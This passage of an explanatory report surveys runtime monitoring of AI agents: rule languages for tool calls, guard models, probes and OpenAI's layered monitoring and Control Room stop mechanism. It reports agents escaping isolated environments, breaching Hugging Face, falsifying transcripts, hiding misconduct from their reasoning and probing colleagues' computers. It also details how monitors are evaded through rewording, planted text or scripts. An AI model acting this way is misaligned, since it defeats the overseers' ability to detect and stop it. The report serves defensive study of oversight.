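Companies that keep their weights closed have reasons to restrict access. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a leak could expose trade secrets and put the public at risk if it helped people misuse the model. Companies have also disputed that deeper access is necessary. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google made the argument, which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

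*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more moderate case for black-box access, describing it as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access lets evaluators test an AI system repeatedly, apply the same methods to any model and see how the system would behave in practice, with fewer risks than deeper access. The paper does not settle when evaluators need deeper access.

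Casper and colleagues think that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. An AI system has so many possible inputs that black-box tests can find failures but cannot show that there are none. With access to internals, evaluators can compute which changes to an input would make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether dangerous abilities resurface.

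Most of this does not apply to a runtime check. The monitor only has to check the input a user has supplied, often within a second, so it has no time to search for other inputs or retrain the model. These methods are useful earlier, when engineers test whether an attacker could get past the monitor.

Some objections to black-box audits also apply to runtime checks. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations often do not reflect how they reached their decisions, which is also a problem for a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. They add that black-box access hides the separate parts of a system. The hospital can't tell whether a refusal came from the rented model or from the provider's filter. If the provider changed the filter, the hospital's false alarm rate might change for no visible reason.

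Access to internals can also help show that a model lacks some information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to them. Text alone would provide weaker evidence, since an evaluator could only collect answers that show no sign of bias. But a single classifier's failure is also weak evidence, because the information could be present in a form that the classifier can't detect.

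Some safeguards proposed for audits suit continuous checks better than others. An evaluator can spend a week in a secure room at the developer's offices, but the hospital needs a check on every answer. Sending the hospital the activations would be risky and impractical. A model with 80 layers of 8,192 activations, stored at two bytes each, would produce about 1.3 megabytes per token. At 50 tokens a second, that is about 66 megabytes a second for each conversation.

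Casper and colleagues describe an alternative for audits in which evaluators run their own analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. A provider could similarly run a probe for customers and return only its score. The hospital might not need to see activations to train the probe. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, so the hospital could send labelled messages and let the provider train the probe.

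An attacker who could see the scores from such a service might reword a message until its score fell below the threshold. The provider could reduce this risk by returning only an alarm, or by sending scores to the hospital's administrators instead of the person typing. The hospital would also have to trust that the provider was running the probe correctly and had retrained it after each change to the model. It could test this without access to the internals by regularly sending new messages that it had labelled itself and counting the false alarms and misses.

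## Written rules for agents' actions: experiments on tool use

A customer who cannot read a model's activations can still see what an agent built on that model does. The agent acts by calling tools. It writes a function's name and arguments, for example to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, and separate software carries out the call. A monitor can hold the call until it has compared the name and arguments with a written rule.

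### Trigger, test and response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a test and a response. The trigger is an event, such as the agent's attempt to call a particular tool, a change in its surroundings or the end of its task. The test is a list of conditions, each a short program that returns true or false. If all of them return true, the system stops the agent, asks the user, runs a prepared action or has the language model reconsider its plan.

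Suppose an agent may delete a file only inside the project folder and only after the user has confirmed the deletion. AgentSpec joins the conditions of a rule with "and", so each requirement needs its own rule. The exclamation mark means "not":

```
rule @keep_deletions_in_project
trigger delete_file
check !inside_project_folder
enforce stop
end

rule @confirm_deletion
trigger delete_file
check !user_confirmed_this_file
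enforce user_inspection
end
```

If the agent tries to delete a project file without confirmation, only the second rule applies, and the system asks the user. If the user agrees, the deletion goes ahead. If the agent tries to delete a holiday photo stored elsewhere, the first rule applies, and the system ends the task.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the programs that check the two conditions. The first program has to work out where the file really is. For example, the path "project/../photos/beach.jpg" starts in the project folder but leads out of it, because ".." means one folder up. The second program has to find a confirmation for that specific file in a record that the agent can't alter. Confirmations also need to expire. Otherwise, if the user approves the deletion of "draft.txt" and the agent later creates a new file with the same name, the old approval would still satisfy the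 second condition.

### What hand-written rules stopped

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first, which writes and runs Python programs, received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. The paper reports more than 90 per cent, which is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the fault the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent.

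The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. The rule against deleting sensitive files was never triggered, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete them.

The second agent plans household tasks for a robot. Without rules, it carried out 69 per cent of the instructions that would damage property, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With rules, it carried out no dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories tested, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquids only onto listed objects such as houseplants, prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. The third agent drives a car, and the rules prevented it from breaking traffic laws in all eight scenarios tested.

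The researchers wrote these rules from the descriptions of dangers in the test collections. The results therefore show that rules can stop dangers someone has already described, but they don't show how many dangers a designer would think of.

Testing the conditions added little time. It took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the programming agent, whose tasks took about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks took about 10 seconds. When a rule requires asking the user, the delay depends on how quickly the user answers.

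### Rules about the order of actions

Many company policies specify what must happen before an action. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Under one rule, a shop's agent may open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

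Agent-C records every tool call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, a solver (a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true) tests whether the agent could still follow every rule after making that call. If it couldn't, the model has to write a different one.

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a guard model that reads the policy in English. The agents handled shop and airline requests from τ-bench, a standard set of customer service tasks in which another language model plays the customer. The researchers added requests for things the policy forbids. The table gives the shop results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, but the times are averages over the shop and the airline.

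| Check | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed with no rule broken | Harmful requests carried out | Time per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 14% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% | 480 s |

Agent-C scored 100 per cent largely because the score measures compliance with the rules that Agent-C enforces. The next column also favours strict enforcement, because it counts any task in which the agent broke a rule as a failure, even if the agent finished the task. The unchecked agent therefore could not have scored above 38 per cent in that column.

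The harm figures are more independent evidence, but they come from only 34 harmful requests, 17 for the shop and 17 for the airline. An agent that carried out none of them could still have a true rate of carrying out harmful requests as high as about 8 per cent. The Agent-C team also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison. AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, 39 per cent against 36.

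Agent-C also helped a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shop's policy in its instructions but still carried out five of the 17 harmful requests. With Agent-C it carried out none, and it completed 80 per cent of ordinary shop tasks, up from 77 per cent.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can correct a tool call while the model is writing it. Companies that rent out models do not provide all the token probabilities this needs, so with their models Agent-C has to reject whole calls and prompt the model again. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, rejecting whole calls reduced completed shop tasks from 42 to 37 per cent and required two-thirds more output.

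The response to a violation also affects the results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested two responses with seven models on artificial procedures made of simple arithmetic steps. In the first, the system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged, which models rarely did. This response improved compliance in five of the seven models. In the second, the system ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four models this was worse than no enforcement, because they had no chance to recover.

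The compliance score counts missing steps as violations, so ending a run early lowers the score even when it would prevent harm. A check would not prevent an irreversible deletion if it let a repeated call through.

### Who writes the rules

Experts wrote the rules in the main AgentSpec and Agent-C experiments. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates much of this work. GPT-4o reads documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, picks out individual policies and translates them into temporal logic. It then makes vague rules more specific and merges duplicates. People may then review the result.

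Some of the rules may still be inaccurate, so ShieldAgent learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each one. This reduces false alarms, but ShieldAgent may allow an action that breaks a rule with little weight.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 draft AgentSpec rules. These rules caught 87 per cent of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. The robot results are hard to interpret because the paper gives 95.56 per cent both as the share of alarms that were correct and as the share of dangerous cases stopped, but also says the rules recognised only 71 per cent of dangerous cases.

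Some of o1's mistakes were obvious. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. It wrote a rule that applied only in the fast lane for a law that limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain. Its rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance only from about 25 km/h or less.

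Kamath and colleagues had better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the shop's rules. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the drafted rules performed exactly as well as the hand-written ones. But that test used only ordinary requests, so it could have missed a gap in the rules that only a dishonest customer would exploit.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that a drafted rule can be free of contradictions and still fail to express the intended requirement. They recommend treating every draft as a proposal, to be checked by an independent tool against the property it is meant to express, with any counterexample returned to the model for another attempt. They discuss machines such as cars and drones, but the same problem arises with tool calls.

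A model might, for example, draft the deletion rule as "the agent may delete a file only if the user has confirmed a deletion". This rule is consistent, and it stops an agent that never asks for confirmation. But the intended property is that the user must have confirmed the deletion of that specific file. Given both statements, a solver can find a case that the draft allows and the property forbids, such as when the user confirms the deletion of file A and the agent deletes file B.

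However, someone has to state the property precisely before a solver can use it, and no solver can determine whether that statement matches what a company meant by a sentence in its handbook. A person has to judge that, preferably using test cases that include harmless actions the rule should allow.

### Whether anyone authorised the action

A correct rule is of little use if the monitor can't tell whether its conditions hold. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recordings of agents at work. Each rule required approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. The rules flagged 70 per cent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a collection of prompt injection tests, but also 29 per cent of the harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97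 per cent of successful attacks and 79 per cent of harmless runs.

The rules raised so many false alarms because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. A rule against payments without approval therefore flags every payment, including those the user asked for. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. They consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

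Recording approvals would help only if the records were trustworthy. In one attack from another collection, the agent called four tools: a database search, a read, "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The monitor treated the third call as an approval because of its name and raised no alarm. It did not check who had confirmed the deletion or what the confirmation covered. Agent-C has a similar weakness because it records customers' approvals through a tool that the agent calls. A model that misinterprets a customer's message could therefore record an approval the customer never gave.

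A rule can also test where information came from, such as whether the agent got a payee's details from a trusted source. Kekatos and colleagues found that such rules distinguish attacks from harmless runs better than the general rules. But an attacker who planted a single line of text could defeat a simple version of such a rule in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the information to the particular lookup that produced it stopped this attack without increasing false alarms.

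### Scripts and long chains of steps

Rules on tool calls work less well when the tool runs programs. If the agent deletes files with a script, it calls Python instead of "delete_file", so neither rule in the example applies. AgentSpec's rules for programming agents therefore search the text of each program for suspicious commands, such as "rm", which deletes files on many systems. But a script can assemble the command from pieces or download more instructions while it runs, and no test can determine for every possible script whether it will delete a file.

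Wang and colleagues describe their text search as an initial safeguard that could be more accurate if it traced how data moves through a program. The rules flagged only three of 25 programs in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program reveals secrets indirectly, for example through its running time.

For file deletions, a designer can avoid this problem by applying the rule when the script tries to delete a file. An operating system can block any deletion outside the project folder, whichever program attempts it. It usually can't detect whether the user confirmed the deletion, so the second requirement still needs a separate check.

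Harm can also result from a series of steps that each look harmless. Kekatos and colleagues applied their general rules to 483 recorded attacks of this kind from the STAC collection. The rules flagged the final, harmful step in 72 per cent of the attacks but raised an alarm before that step in only 12 per cent.

Rules can handle some of these cases by adding up amounts or counting steps. If an agent may pay up to 500 euros without approval, it could make ten payments of 400 euros. A limit of 500 euros a day would stop it at the second payment, but someone has to think of that limit in advance. If the agent sends a confidential report as twenty short emails, no simple total shows what it is doing. These rules also cannot test whether the wording of a message is harmful.

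### Handing the judgement to a guard model

A guard model can read the whole conversation and judge whether the user wanted a payment, what a script is for, or where a series of steps is leading. Pramod and colleagues' action monitors achieved near-perfect results on prompt injection, which suggests that this can work.

Chen and colleagues measured the cost of this kind of judgement on recordings of web agents, some of them under attack. The ranges in the table cover two types of attack.

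| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Time per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges the whole policy at once | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 s |
| GPT-4o judges each rule separately | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 s |

Even the fastest method took more than 2,000 times as long as one AgentSpec test, although a recording contains several actions and may need several tests. Judging each rule separately also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm.

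ShieldAgent saves time by checking only the rules relevant to the agent's current action. It uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition in a rule is true, and then a program checks whether those answers satisfy the rule. If a model wrongly decides that the user gave consent, the program reaches the wrong verdict even though its logic is correct.

ShieldAgent also did less well when it checked an agent during tasks and gave it feedback. On GitLab, a site for software developers, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose from 23 to 51 per cent, so about half still violated the policy. On a map site, the share rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

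Newer guard models may well be more accurate than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a language model may give different verdicts on the same record, while a rule always gives the same one. When Elkoussy and Perez used a language model to check whether the record supported agents' answers, they asked it five times about each run and averaged the verdicts.

In a cascade, only cases that the rules cannot settle would need this slower judgement. AgentSpec supports this by letting a rule call a language model to examine the situation before the agent continues. If 5 per cent of actions needed a 6-second review, the average delay would be 0.3 seconds per action. Exact conditions should stay outside the model's control, because a misleading comment in a script might lead a guard model to classify a deletion as safe but cannot change which folder the file is in.

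## What deployed monitoring shows: delays, costs and coverage

OpenAI runs a cascade on its own AI agents and has published some of the delays and costs. It expanded the system after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the new version. The system looks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends, such as deceiving someone, acting without authorisation or manipulating an evaluation.

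### Four layers

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI describe four layers:

- **Layer 0: probes.** These read the agent's activations. OpenAI sets their thresholds to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- **Layer 1: a reviewing model.** This reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
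- **Layer 2: an investigating agent.** This can read the agent's full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
- **Layer 3: cross-checks.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

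The cross-checks matter because some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their transcripts. A network log kept by separate equipment will record an internet connection even if the transcript has been falsified.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect previously unseen kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the probes flag 10 per cent of traffic, the reviewing model receives that 10 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, or 14.5 per cent in all. If it finds three worrying cases in the random sample, the probes have probably missed about 60.

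Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt, and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. NDTV Profit gives the probes' sensitivity as the reason, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to save much computation. Skipping the probes removes the risk that they miss a case, but with the invented figures above it requires about seven times as many reviews.

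For these two kinds of traffic, reviews run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. A turn ends when the agent hands control back, and may last seconds or hours. OpenAI is therefore moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

When a monitor raises an alarm during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. It does so because lowering the reward might teach the model to keep its misconduct out of its reasoning instead of giving it up, which OpenAI has seen agents do. Leaving the reward unchanged preserves the monitor's signal, but training may then reinforce misconduct that earned a high reward. The signal may weaken anyway. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as expecting "significantly reduced confidence" in its current monitoring if future models' reasoning continues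 to become harder to monitor.

Training also doesn't wait for the investigations to finish. Most of the system therefore consists of after-the-fact checks.

### From the action to the stop

OpenAI has published time limits for the stages of its response. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stated that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. NDTV Profit adds that high-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes. *Control Room*, a system OpenAI announced in November, cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it.

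| Step | Published figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's action to a review | 30 minutes | A goal; reviews now wait for the end of a turn or a summary |
| From a concern to an alert | 30 minutes | A goal |
| From the alert to a member of staff | 15 minutes | Typical time when urgent notifications are switched on |
| From there to a decision | 30 minutes | A rule for alerts of the highest priority |
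| From the decision to the end of output | 35 seconds | A stated maximum |

If every step took that long, the total would be about an hour and three-quarters. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that is only about half a per cent of the total. Automatic pauses, which some critical alerts already trigger, could save far more time because they don't wait for staff.

In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped an environment that should have been isolated and contacted a chatbot on the internet. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

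An agent can make many tool calls in that time. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, uses 100 tokens for each call and waits one second for each result. It would make a call every three seconds, or 11 calls in 35 seconds, 300 in 15 minutes and 3,000 in two and a half hours. A hundred such agents running at once would make 30,000 calls before an alert that takes 15 minutes to arrive.

Whether the alert comes too late depends on the harm. An agent can send a confidential file with one call, and no later review can undo that. Breaking into another company's computers may take thousands of calls, so an alert after the first few hundred can still prevent the worst of it. Preventing harm that takes a single call requires a blocking check, such as the AgentSpec rules that Wang and colleagues tested, or a barrier that keeps the agent away from the file. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists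 isolated environments and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. Even the 35-second step would be too slow for a car that has 0.7 seconds to start braking.

False alarms can add much longer delays. Diario TI reports that OpenAI gets too many of them to keep urgent notifications on around the clock for all its work. Only alerts about training the most advanced models can wake somebody at night. Notifications about employees' use of Codex are off, and those about other work go out during office hours, so an alert at six on a Friday evening might wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity that triggered a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.

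### How Control Room stops a job

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops jobs such as training experiments and evaluations. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room issues an identifier, which the job sends with every request for a model's output. Before answering, the inference engines, which are the software that runs the model, check with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitor sends Control Room the identifier, and the engines refuse all further requests from that job.

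The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from caching, which means that an engine stores each permission for a while instead of querying Control Room for every request. If an engine receives 1,000 requests a second from one job and stores each permission for 30 seconds, it queries Control Room only once for every 30,000 requests. But if a stop order arrives just after a query, the job can continue for almost 30 seconds. Storing permissions for only one second would nearly eliminate the delay, but Control Room would have to handle 30 times as many queries.

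OpenAI put the stopping mechanism in the engines that supply the models' output rather than in the code of each job. Many teams write that code and change it often, whereas all jobs get their output from the models through a small number of shared routes. An engine can refuse a request even if the job's own code is faulty. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job itself may keep running without new output from the model. A program that an agent had already started might therefore continue until somebody stopped it separately.

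Control Room is fail-closed, so the engines refuse every request if the service is down and cannot give permission. OpenAI's Guardrails library for chat assistants does the opposite by default. Refusing everything is safer but makes all the research depend on one service. If Control Room were down for 0.1 per cent of the year, every job that relies on it would lose almost nine hours.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, which has not published independent measurements of Control Room under different conditions. CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how often it has stopped jobs with the system or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

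### A replay of the July incident

In July, agents escaped from their isolated environment during cybersecurity evaluations. The problem was a gap in coverage rather than delay, since OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors during those evaluations, according to Diario TI. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its most advanced models and on the training of those models, which it considered the riskiest work.

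OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the expanded system switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene. Nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

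The margin is large enough to allow for some mistakes. Even if staff had taken two and a half hours to stop the agents, as they did in September, more than 27 hours would have remained. But the incident began in an evaluation, and notifications go out only during office hours except when the most advanced models are being trained. If the alert had come at the start of a weekend without triggering an automatic pause, the agents could have reached Hugging Face before anyone read it.

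The replay also tested the system on an incident its designers already knew about. Wang and colleagues' experiments with AgentSpec had the same limitation. A new incident might involve behaviour that the monitors don't recognise, or agents that reveal less in their reasoning.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a similar test on a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. New safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model had explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason and had tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. A stricter reviewer might have rated that attempt as more serious, since a more capable model could have succeeded.

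### A fifth of the computation

In the August announcement, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference compute is the computation a model uses to produce its output. The share varies substantially across kinds of training and evaluation.

The 20 per cent estimate applies only to the computation that OpenAI monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company has not disclosed what share of its total computation this is. If the share were 30 per cent, monitoring would add 6 per cent to the total. A spokesperson said that the cost relates to internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers.

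Even so, 20 per cent is far more than Anthropic's chat classifiers added in their production trial, which was less than 1 per cent. One reason is that Anthropic's guard model read only the few exchanges that the probe escalated, while OpenAI's reviewing model reads all the traffic that skips the probes. If a token costs five times as much to write as to read, just reading the agent's output once with a reviewing model of the same size would cost 20 per cent as much as writing it.

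Long tasks can require a monitor to read much more. If an agent works for 20 turns and adds 5,000 tokens in each, the whole record is 100,000 tokens long. A monitor that reread the whole record after every turn would process 1.05 million tokens in total, more than ten times as many. OpenAI reduces this reading by having the reviewing model read only recent activity and leaving the full history to the investigating agent. An operator can also store and reuse the results of earlier processing, as Tillman and Mossing did.

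An investigation's cost has no natural upper limit because the investigating agent may write a long analysis, run programs and search through logs, whereas a chat classifier only produces a score. Anthropic's classifiers compare text with a list of forbidden content, while OpenAI's monitors have to work out whether an action was authorised, which may depend on an instruction the monitored agent received hours earlier.

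A smaller reviewing model would use less computation but might miss more cases. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on Terra or Luna, two other models in the same series. OpenAI acknowledges that this comparison favours Sol, because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for that model.

The 20 per cent figure is an estimate from August, when OpenAI was still expanding the system, and the cost may have changed since. OpenAI may find savings like those from Anthropic's redesign, though a probe can replace less of the work when the monitor has to follow a long series of actions.

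### Who is covered and what escapes

OpenAI monitors all internal use of Codex, and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It monitors most work with models that it ranks between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra in capability. METR and Redwood Research examined the earlier monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August and found gaps that could have left some agent activity unmonitored. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

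An adapted version of the system covers customers' agents that use tools and run on models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. NDTV Profit reports that flagged cases from these agents do not routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Where the software supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. A hospital that rented such a model would get a warning it could not have produced itself, but its own staff would have to decide what to do. The monitor may also have less context if OpenAI has agreed not to keep the hospital's data.

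None of these figures measures how much the monitors miss. OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but according to Diario TI, it has not published the detection rates. Even with those rates, outsiders would know only how well the monitors detect the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tested.

The random sample of unflagged traffic can reveal other kinds of problem, but only if they are common enough. If the probes missed 20 cases, a 5 per cent sample would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. If they missed a single serious case, the chance would be only 5 per cent. The reviewing model would also have to recognise the case as a problem. That model reviews all traffic that skips the probes, but no sample exists to show what it overlooks there.

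Public incident reports can't reliably show how many incidents occur. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months under a voluntary scheme, which it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Such reports can include only behaviour that somebody noticed and the company chose to publish. The 15-minute detection in September is also a single case, and it would not be surprising even if half of all detections took longer.

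OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring as one of several sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Operators could estimate the monitors' miss rate more directly by hiding test cases in ordinary traffic. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent test cases of one kind, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent of such cases.
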